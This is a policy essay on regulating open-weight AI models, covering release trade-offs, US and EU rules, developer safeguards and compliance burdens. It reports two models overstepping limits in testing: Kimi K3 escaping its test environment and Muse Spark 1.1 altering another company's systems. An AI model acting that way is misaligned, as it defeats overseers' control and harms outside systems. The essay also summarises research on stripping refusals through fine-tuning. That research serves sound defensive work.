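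Either scheme could become a legal duty without banning open weights. The difficult cases would be models that never reach the last stage. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too dangerous for any level of access, which would leave most of the world without them. The concern raised in the industry letter about power in the hands of a few companies is most serious for these models, because those companies could still use them.

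### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how irreversibility and marginal risk interact. Suppose a company can either publish a model's weights or sell access through its servers. Either way, there is a 2% chance that the model has a serious danger the company has not discovered. If it does, criminals cause $100 million of damage a month until somebody stops them.

With a closed model, the company notices the problem and fixes it after two months. With an open model, the damage continues for 24 months, until defenders have repaired the systems that the criminals attack. The expected damage is

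closed: 0.02 × $100 million × 2 = $4 million,

open: 0.02 × $100 million × 24 = $48 million.

So the same chance of a mistake leads to twelve times as much expected damage if the company publishes the weights. These figures assume that the criminals could have done none of the damage without the new model. Let m be the share of the damage that they could not have done without it. If m is 10%, the criminals would have caused the other 90% anyway with existing models.

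Now suppose that publishing the weights brings the public $16 million more in benefits than selling access would. The company can also run an extra check before release, which costs $6 million, including the delay, and removes half of the dangers the company would otherwise miss. In millions of dollars, the net result is 16 − 48m for publishing without the check, 10 − 24m for publishing after it, and −4m for keeping the model closed. The check is never worthwhile for the closed model, because it saves at most $2 million.

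| Choice | m = 10% | m = 40% | m = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish without the check | **11.2** | −3.2 | −32 |
| Check, then publish | 7.6 | **0.4** | −14 |
| Keep the model closed | −0.4 | −1.6 | **−4** |

The best choice depends on m. If m is below 25%, the check costs more than it saves, so the company should publish without it. Between 25% and 50%, the company should run the check and then publish. Above 50%, it should keep the model closed, even though it could run the check. People who disagree about open weights may therefore agree about irreversibility and disagree only about the value of m.

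The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the harm. If the damage were $1 billion a month, they would fall to 2.5% and 5%. This is one reason people who worry about biological weapons want strict checks even for models that add little to what is already available.

The timing of competitors' releases also matters. Suppose m is 100% today, but a competitor will publish an equally capable model in six months whatever the company does. The company's release then causes only the first six months of damage, at an expected cost of $12 million. Publishing now beats keeping the model closed by $8 million, and the check barely covers its cost. This is a good argument for publishing if the forecast is right. But if two companies each expect the other to publish, both can use it to justify a release that neither would otherwise have made.

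The company may skip the check even when it is well worth the money to society, because the company pays the $6 million while hospitals and other victims bear most of the damage. This is the reason to make the check a duty. The example leaves out people who value open access for its own sake, or who fear that closed companies will abuse their power. They would value the benefit of publication at much more than $16 million.

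### What governments have chosen

American policy has favoured open weights for some time. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to audit certain closed models more capable than any widely available open one, because their abilities would give early warning of what open models could soon do. In July 2025, President Trump's AI plan called for developers to make open-weight models freely available to anyone in the world, according to Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025).

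The voluntary testing framework of August 2026 continued in this direction. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Participating companies give the government 30 days to review a model before release. During that time, they limit their employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. The framework also said that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released.

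The government may have changed its position since. Officials had already told AI companies on August 4 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a *WIRED* report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. But the government had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it had made the change.

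The original exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. NTIA's early-warning argument is a good reason to test closed models first, but testing one company's closed model does not show whether another company made a mistake in its open one. A 30-day review is also more useful for an open model, because its developer cannot act on problems found after release.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues for reviewing both open-weight and closed models, citing two that misbehaved in testing. According to cybersecurity researchers, the open-weight Kimi K3 escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's system. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems after a testing contractor misconfigured the model's internet access. Meta disclosed this on August 5, almost four weeks after it began selling access to the model. It plans to publish the weights of the next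 version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the original framework, a decision to publish the weights could remove a model from review when review would be most useful.

The European Union exempts developers of open models from some duties. Article 53 of the AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

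The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents, as a closed developer must. By the estimates given earlier, Inkling's training compute is slightly above the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and Kimi K2.5's is below it. Moonshot would therefore have less paperwork if its licence qualified for the exemption and the EU did not designate the model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

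The EU's approach is better designed than the original American one because it waives documents that are less necessary when anyone can inspect the model, but keeps the duty to assess severe risks. Its main weakness is the compute threshold, as Kimi K2.5 illustrates. The Act also gives developers little guidance on what counts as adequately reducing a risk they cannot monitor.

### Foreign models and domestic rules

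Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so neither American duties on American developers nor a voluntary US framework covers them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

This weakens the case for strict domestic duties on models that are no better than those Chinese developers have already published. Preventing a US startup from releasing a model slightly worse than Kimi K3 will hinder few attackers, and it may only send the startup's customers to Moonshot. Domestic duties can do the most good when a US company plans to publish something better than any existing open model. The closed frontier is mostly American, so publishing the weights of a leading US model could give everyone, including Chinese developers, an ability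 they would otherwise have waited months to get.

Export controls are a limited substitute for duties on developers. The United States can restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese developers, which makes it harder for them to train large models, though distillation and better methods partly make up for this. But export controls cannot stop a user in Brazil from downloading a model from a server in China. They also don't affect models that people have already downloaded, which take far less computing power to fine-tune than they took to train.

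Exports of American weights are also awkward to control because US export rules generally exclude information that is already public, so a developer that publishes its weights takes them outside the rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but not on published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the controls.

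Governments have some power over domestic businesses that serve foreign models. The Manhattan Institute notes that cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and specialists such as Together AI, can offer Chinese open-weight models to their customers. These hosts control their own servers, so a law could require them to filter requests and ban abusive users, much as closed developers do. It could also require websites to take down models that fail a test. A determined attacker would avoid these controls by running a private copy, but many users would rather not buy and maintain the machines. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign developers that put their models on the European market, though it would be harder to enforce against a company with no staff or money in Europe.

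Hedlin thinks the United States should compete instead of retreating. The government would promise to pay developers, perhaps tens of billions of dollars in total, but only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin also suggests that leading closed laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to distil their models. Because payment would depend on meeting the safety standards, the plan resembles a government-funded testing duty.

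Hedlin also makes a diplomatic argument that if the United States and China both publish frontier models, each can offer to accept the same safety rules. If the United States has no open-weight model capable enough for the rules to cover, China may see its proposals as an attempt to cripple a competitor. This is plausible, but it does not mean that the United States must publish the most dangerous models before negotiating about them. Hedlin would also share with China methods for making open models safer, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The plan will achieve much less without better ways to remove dangerous abilities and make safeguards hard to strip out.

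### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law that required a licence to publish weights would face a constitutional challenge. Opponents of licensing argue that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment, just as publishing a scientific paper or a computer program is. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they speak.

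Open-weight developers have a partial precedent in the encryption disputes of the 1990s. At the time, the US government required a licence to post source code for strong encryption online, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court agreed that source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but recognized that the government may have an interest in what the code does.

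The objectors have a harder case to make for weights than for source code. Source code plainly communicates ideas, because programmers write it and read one another's work. Weights are billions of numbers that training produces and no person can read directly. Most people download them to run the model, so a government could argue that it is regulating a tool. But researchers also publish and study weights to learn how models work, and a rule broad enough to cover those researchers would look more like a restriction on science.

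A licensing law for open weights would be vulnerable to challenge in court if officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought a model was too risky, or delay their answer indefinitely. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt court review. A law for open weights would probably be easier to defend if it applied only to very capable models, specified the tests in advance, and let the developer publish unless the government obtained a court order within a short period. Officials would then have to show a judge evidence of a specific danger, which they could do only if somebody had tested the model properly.

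## Which safeguards still work once weights are public

An open-weight developer that gets a bad test result needs a safeguard that still works once strangers have the weights, and several of the eight common safeguards do not.

| Safeguard | What becomes of it after release | Who else could take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Still works, but testing only the original version is no longer enough | Governments, researchers and fine-tuners |
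| Misuse filters and account monitoring | Impossible on private copies | Companies that run the model for customers |
| Security of weights | Pointless for published weights, still necessary for anything held back | Nobody |
| Incident reporting | Weaker, because the developer sees few incidents | Hosts, fine-tuners and victims |
| Independent audit | Unchanged for the developer's decisions, easier for the model itself | Anyone with the skill to examine the weights |
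| Separation of safety staff | Unchanged until release, with little left to decide afterwards | Nobody |
| Whistleblower protection | Unchanged | Nobody |
| Withdrawal of a model | Impossible for existing copies | Hosts and repositories can stop offering it |

Security still matters after a model's weights are public, because a developer that tests how dangerous someone could make the model has to build a dangerous version of it. Thieves would want that version more than the public one. OpenAI built such versions of gpt-oss-120b in 2025 and kept them private.

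Publishing a model's weights helps outside auditors, who can then examine them directly. But Casper and colleagues point out that some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith testers from legal action, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. Requiring developers to promise not to sue such testers would cost them almost nothing, whatever their size.

Filters and withdrawal need replacements. A developer can build some of these into the model before release, and other companies can provide some afterwards.

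### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals takes little effort because the model still has the knowledge they withheld. If the model never learned that knowledge, an attacker has to train the model on it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology that could be relevant to weapons out of the training data. A program searched every document for a list of technical terms. Documents with at least two of them went to a small AI classifier to check whether they were about the dangerous subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

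The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the weapons-related questions they did no better than guessing, at least when they could not compare a list of possible answers. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by training them on 305 million tokens of text about it, over 10,000 steps that each adjusted the weights slightly. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with older protections. Further training on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the older protections.

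In money terms, the attack was still cheap. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, that is

2 × 17 × $4 = $136.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run such an attack can probably run a longer one, but they think the real obstacle would be getting suitable training text. The questions and documents they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material would be harder to collect, though they don't say how much harder.

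The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them. On a set of 1,000 questions, they did well once they could read a summary of the relevant scientific paper. Circuit breaking, an extra round of training that scrambles how a model processes harmful subjects, made supplying the information less effective. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the papers. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model.

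All this evidence comes from fairly small models answering quiz questions, which is very different from making a weapon. Filtering also seems to work better for some harms than others. Leaving toxic text out of the training data does not reliably stop a model from being toxic, perhaps because being rude requires no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering. They consider it an open question whether filtering can remove knowledge of how to attack computers while keeping knowledge of how to defend them.

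This gap is serious because the best evidence that open-weight models can be dangerous concerns cyberattacks. If Z.ai is right that GLM-5.3 learned to hack from general practice at software development, there may be no set of documents to leave out of the training data.

How thoroughly a developer filters its data also matters. OpenAI filtered harmful material from the training data of gpt-oss-120b and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Yet *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. This does not contradict the *Deep Ignorance* results, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing it. But a developer's claim to have "filtered the data" is not very informative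 without details of the filtering.

Developers rarely offer more than that. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that big companies can afford this kind of filtering but are "incredibly secretive" about whether they do it.

### Training a model to resist modification

Another approach is to publish a model that knows dangerous things but is hard to change. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a training method for this as the first to withstand rigorous attack. Dozens of other defences have followed, and their inventors often report that a model survived thousands of steps of hostile training. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences last for several hundred steps when other people retest them.

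*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic retest. It tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it then answered harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities poses little threat. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it.

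The 2024 method reduced the worst score for one Llama 3 model from 0.88 to 0.76. But it also made the model much less useful before any attack, cutting its score on the general test from 0.45 to about 0.18. Few developers would accept that loss for so little protection.

The team itself also applied seven defences to three models. Four of the defences made almost no difference to the two models already trained to follow instructions. Defences did better against a deliberately weak attack. One defence, which the team had tuned for that attack, cut the harmfulness of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07, but it failed against the full-strength version. Such defences might therefore stop a careless user, and might also help well-meaning fine-tuners, who can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by training it on harmless data.

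Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that make a model refuse harmful requests, so their findings are not evidence against data filtering.

A regulator should probably give no credit for tamper resistance until independent testers have tried to break it. Casper and colleagues point out that even a defence that survives thousands of fine-tuning steps may add only minutes of work and tens of dollars to an attack.

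### Keeping risky knowledge in a removable part

A developer that filters virology out of its training data cannot sell a vaccine laboratory a model with virology knowledge unless it pays for a second training run. Modular training is meant to produce both versions, with and without that knowledge, from one run.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to train a model with small extra modules throughout it, one for each risky subject. Virology text, for example, always trains the virology module but trains the rest of the model only part of the time. Ordinary text trains the rest of the model as usual, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the model learns to work with or without it. Before publishing the weights, the developer would delete the virology module, removing much of the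 model's specialist knowledge of the subject. Vetted customers could use the full model on the developer's servers.

The team measured what was left with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to do equally well ÷ the ordinary model's full training.

A model with a ratio of 0.6 on virology predicts virology papers as well as an ordinary model that is 60% of the way through training. It keeps much of its skill at this task, but some of that skill comes from knowing general English rather than virology.

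In the main experiment, the team trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as training separate filtered models, and it produced five versions from one training run. When the team labelled only half of the training text by subject, deleting modules worked better than filtering, with an average ratio of 0.60 rather than 0.85 on the subjects they wanted to remove. They think a module that has begun to specialize in virology also absorbs most of the unlabelled virology text.

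Models of up to 5 billion parameters gave similar results, and the removed knowledge became harder to recover as the models grew. But the recovery test was mild, using about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. The team expects that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the knowledge. The team measured how well the models predicted text and did not test whether anyone could use them to cause harm. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

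A follow-up, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), proposes a version for finished mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. The developer adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, cleans up any left in the rest of the model, and removes the new experts before release. This would cost much less than retraining from scratch, and a company that builds on someone else's weights could also use it. But earlier attempts to remove hazardous knowledge after a model had learned it usually failed, so this method needs the same hostile retesting.

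### Testing the version an attacker would build

None of these methods is reliable enough for a developer to assume it worked. The developer can learn more by attacking its own model before release and testing the result.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company examined whether attackers could raise gpt-oss-120b to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks. For biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

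In the study, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They first produced a version that almost never refused requests and kept its abilities, then produced others with further training in biology or hacking.

| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|
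| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one test, worse on the other three |
| Outside biology tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio | Similar to o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking puzzles of professional difficulty | Slightly better than before modification, but below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, and none for o3 either |

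OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Its internal safety group concluded that the modified gpt-oss-120b was also below High, and the company published the weights of the unmodified version. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already did about as well as the unmodified version.

This is the best public example of such a test, but it has important limits. Wallace and colleagues had little training data for some skills, gave the model fairly simple tools, and did not try to restore the biology content that OpenAI had filtered out. They also left the rival open models unmodified, which overstated how much gpt-oss-120b added, though this erred on the side of caution. OpenAI itself set the threshold, carried out the attack and judged the result.

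A less skilled developer would pass this test more easily. If its team is bad at modifying models, the modified version will look harmless, and even an honest report will be falsely reassuring. Any duty to run the test should therefore require the developer to state how much money, data and expertise it used, and should let outsiders run the test too.

The developer also needs a safety margin for techniques that people invent later. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research from 2023 on ways to improve a finished model. Most of them helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. An improvement of that size would make Kimi K2.5, with its estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perform like a model trained with

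5 × 5.8 × 10²⁴ = 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That is probably too pessimistic for a recent model, because developers now make many of these improvements themselves before release. OpenAI's hacking version improved only slightly for this reason. But a margin of zero would assume that nobody will ever do better than the developer's own team.

Few developers seem to run such tests. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families from 2025. The documentation for six mentioned removing unsafe data, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tests of modified versions, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise found no public sign that leading open-weight developers test their models thoroughly with the safeguards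 removed. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders can't tell.

### Releasing in stages

Casper and colleagues describe several steps a developer could take before full release, such as a trial with selected users or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. The fine-tuning service is especially useful because the developer can see what people try to turn the model into. At this stage the developer would usually not restrict customers' training data, so that it can see what they would do with the weights.

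How much a stage reveals depends on how many people take part. Suppose one session in 100,000 involves a dangerous use that the developer had not thought of. The chance of seeing at least one such session among N is

1 − 0.99999ᴺ,

which is about 18% for 20,000 sessions and 95% for 300,000. A trial with a few security partners can find problems that the partners know to look for, but it will probably miss rare surprises.

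Adding more users to a staged release won't expose a patient criminal who knows that the weights are coming, because that criminal will wait for them instead of experimenting on a monitored server. Staged release should therefore be better at finding accidents and unexpected abilities than at finding determined attackers, and it does not replace adversarial testing by the developer.

Between closed and fully open release, a developer can keep part of the model on its own servers, tie the model to approved hardware, or publish it in encrypted form. Splitting a model slows it down, though, and attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Current encryption methods work on models with tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Casper and colleagues treat these options as possible steps toward open release, since users cannot run the whole model independently.

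None of the ten developers surveyed mentioned staged release. Z.AI and Thinking Machines have since adopted it, so it is practical, but there is little public evidence about how often a stage changes the final decision.

### What other companies can see and do

After release, people other than the original developer see most of what happens to the model. Williams and colleagues call anyone who modifies another developer's model a downstream developer. Downstream developers range from hobbyists to multinationals. The repository Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of them modified versions of others.

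| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see | A duty that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its training data, its tests and its own service | Private copies and other people's changes | Test modified versions and warn users which changes are risky |
| Fine-tuner | Its own changes and their purpose | Much of how the original was made | Retest after risky changes |
| Host that runs the model | Customers' requests and accounts | Copies that run elsewhere | Filter requests, ban abusers and report incidents |
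| Repository | Uploaded files, descriptions and download counts | What people do after downloading | Label modified models and remove dangerous ones |

Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone and binding rules for original developers, who would have to consider how others might change their models. If that proved insufficient, duties could extend to some fine-tuners. These duties would cover only fine-tuners of already regulated models who either had knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had some other reason to think their changes could create an unacceptable risk. They would have to register and show either that their changes did not raise the risk too far or that they had taken measures to control it.

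This would spare nearly all hobbyists and businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. It would also close a loophole that Williams and colleagues describe, in which a company sets up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. Criminals will not register, but the authorities could act against them for not registering, without waiting for an attack.

The requirement that the original model already be regulated is harder to defend. It keeps the scheme small, but any mistake in the trigger for regulating the original model also affects modified versions. Kimi K2.5, for example, falls below the compute thresholds, so unless a regulator designated it, someone could turn it into a specialized hacking model without any duties under the scheme.

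The EU already has a rule for modifiers, though a narrow one. The AI Act recognizes that people can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, which can make the modifier a provider with a provider's duties. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's AI Office expected this to affect very few of them. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 give a rough test: a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Inkling, that would be

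(1.1 × 10²⁵) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A fine-tuner that used 1% of the original compute would need to use over thirty times more to count as a provider under this test. Removing a model's refusals takes much less than 1%, so someone who did only that would not become a provider. The test is easy to apply and protects small businesses, but it measures how much compute the modifier used, and changes that need little compute can be dangerous.

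Hosts and repositories have received less attention, and Williams and colleagues leave them for further research. A host could filter requests, check who its customers are and switch the model off, much as a closed developer can. Whoever controls the servers should have these duties, even if someone else trained the model. A company that only rents out computers usually cannot see the requests, and making it inspect everything its customers run would raise serious privacy problems.

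Model repositories can inspect the files they host but can't monitor how people use them. Casper and colleagues report that Hugging Face and similar sites struggle to find models that break their rules, because there are so many and testing each one is expensive. Tracing which models were derived from which would help, but mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in the weights, though ordinary modifications can erase it.

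A more realistic duty would cover only models built on a short list of dangerous original models. Uploaders would have to name the original, and the repository would test the most popular versions and respond quickly to complaints. Many altered models are easy to find today because their makers advertise them as "uncensored", but they would presumably stop if the label led to removal, so the repository could not rely on descriptions for long. Removal would also inconvenience safety researchers, who need such models, so the repository might offer them verified access.

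### What a developer could have to show before release

No test can show that nobody will ever make a model dangerous, so a law that demanded such proof would effectively ban open weights. But a developer can show that a skilled team with a stated budget tried to push the model past a stated limit and failed. OpenAI's study comes close to this, so requiring this kind of evidence is feasible, at least for a rich company. The evidence is better for biology, where many tests exist and OpenAI's modifications made a clear difference, than for dangers that nobody has thought to test.

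A developer that relies on data filtering could have to report which subjects it filtered, how much it removed, and how well the model did after someone tried to teach it the missing material. The evidence supports counting filtering as partial protection against biological misuse, but not yet as protection against cyberattacks. Checking the report would mean inspecting the developer's records, because mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a large model still take far too much computation to produce.

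Requiring modular training would be premature, and requiring tamper-resistant training would mostly reward methods that fail. A staging plan is easier to justify because it takes little effort. The developer should state in advance which results would stop the release, since a company that has already announced a date will be tempted to explain away bad ones.

The law would still have to say how large a budget tests should assume an attacker has. Marginal risk suggests an upper limit. Suppose somebody could spend $2 million to give an already public model the same dangerous ability. Attackers with more than $2 million gain little from the new release, so the developer needs to test only what people with less could do. The limit would fall as public models improved, so a regulator would have to keep estimating it.

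## Whether startups can carry safeguards built for large laboratories

OpenAI had the experts and the money to attack its own model before it published the weights. A startup may lack both, and keeping its model closed does not provide them. Many of the safeguards governments now ask for are designed for companies with several departments.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a good example. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of every kind.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

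1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) and keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the faults;
3. an outside auditor who assesses the controls independently;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that hears from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company acts.

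The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The six companies already followed several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), so the accord largely describes how big developers already work.

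On December 3 the companies agreed on dates. By December 31, 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline without receiving its audit report until 2028.

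### The four layers in a company of forty

A hypothetical lab has 40 employees and a budget of $30 million a year. Staff cost $350,000 each, $14 million in total, and most of the rest goes to computing. The lab downloads a strong open-weight model, trains it further to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and sells access through its own servers. Its board has two founders, two investors and one outsider. Because the lab keeps its modified weights private, it can filter requests and switch the model off, so any trouble complying with the accord comes from its size.

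For the internal controls, somebody has to build tests and filters, and somebody has to respond when an alarm goes off at three in the morning. A week has 168 hours, so a desk that is never empty takes

168 ÷ 40 = 4.2

full-time workers, or about five after holidays and illness. That is an eighth of the lab, but a thousandth of a company of 5,000. The lab will more likely have its engineers take turns carrying a phone. This is good enough for most purposes, even for fairly strict reporting rules. SB 53, for example, shortens its usual deadline for incident reports to 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. A lab with a rota could meet a deadline like that. A lab with one safety specialist, who is on holiday, might not.

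The checking team is harder to shrink because its members should not have built the controls they check. In a lab this small, the only people who understand the filters well enough to check them are probably the ones who wrote them. The lab can hire someone else to check them, but she will answer to the founder, as safety officers in small firms usually do.

An outside audit costs money but requires few staff, and a company with one model and one product is quicker to audit than Google. The board committee also costs little, but the lab has only one director who is neither a founder nor an investor. It needs at least one more such director to form the committee, and the founders and investors have to accept that these two people can delay a release.

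| Layer | What the lab adds | Invented yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Three engineers | $1.05 million |
| Checking team | One person | $0.35 million |
| Outside auditor | One audit a year | $0.4 million |
| Board committee | Fees for two outside directors, and support for their work | $0.2 million |
| Total | | $2 million |

### What compliance costs

Real figures are harder to find, especially for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, perhaps because small companies owe little under either law. *SB 53 FAQs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an earlier version of the bill, makes the same point in response to the worry that a patchwork of state rules could drive small developers out of business. This is a fair defence of laws that impose few duties on small developers, but it doesn't show how heavier duties would affect them.

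The nearest estimates concern other Californian rules, and two of them come from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* looks at a rule under the state's privacy law that requires companies to carry out risk assessments. The state's official estimate was 120 hours of work in the first year and 18 to 36 hours a year after that. AEI asked chatbots to answer as a compliance officer, and Claude's and Grok's estimates were 400 to 580 hours in the first year and 150 to 240 hours a year after that.

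Using four language models, AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* estimated that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cost a company $2 million to $6 million over ten years.

Neither estimate is very reliable. A government proposing a rule has a reason to estimate low, and a think tank that dislikes rules has a reason to estimate high. The chatbots had no records of what companies had spent, and AEI itself calls compliance estimates notoriously unreliable. Both rules also concern the use of data and software in ordinary business, which is very different from testing a model for help with cyberattacks. The figures still give a sense of scale, and even 580 hours is less than a third of one employee's year.

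The burden of a fixed cost depends on the size of the budget that has to absorb it:

share of budget = fixed yearly cost ÷ yearly budget.

| Yearly cost | Share of the lab's $30 million | Share of a $10 billion research budget |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1018, AEI's low estimate: $200,000 | 0.7% | 0.002% |
| AB 1018, AEI's high estimate: $600,000 | 2% | 0.006% |
| The four layers, invented: $2 million | 6.7% | 0.02% |

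A large developer would need more than $2 million to run all four layers, because it has more models and far more users to monitor. But even $200 million would be only 2% of its budget, less than a third of the small lab's share.

Delay may matter more than any of this. The lab spends $2.5 million a month whether or not it has anything to sell, so a safety review that delays its only product by a month costs more than all four layers do in a year. An incumbent can rely on revenue from its other products during the review. A regulator who wants to help startups should probably focus more on speeding up reviews than on shortening the forms.

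### What developers do in practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most recent broad comparison of developers. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the areas. The "Current harms" grade depends more than the others on how the models behave in tests, and less on what the company has written down.

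| Developer | Kind | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Incumbent, closed | C+ | B− | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | Incumbent, mostly closed | C | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Incumbent, mostly closed | C | C | C+ | C− |
| Meta | Incumbent, open and closed | D+ | D− | D+ | D+ |
| Z.AI | Open-weight | D− | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Very large, mostly open-weight | D− | C− | F | D− |
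| xAI | Well funded, mostly closed | F | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | Open-weight | F | F | F | F |

The grades only partly fit the idea that safeguards need money and control of the weights. The top three companies are rich developers of closed models, but Alibaba has plenty of money and gets a D−, and xAI fails even though it has SpaceX's backing and keeps its main models closed. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of size, release model and country.

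Z.AI and Alibaba also fail on risk assessment but do much better on current harms, where they beat Meta. This suggests that their low overall grades come more from tests they did not run or did not report than from harmful model behavior.

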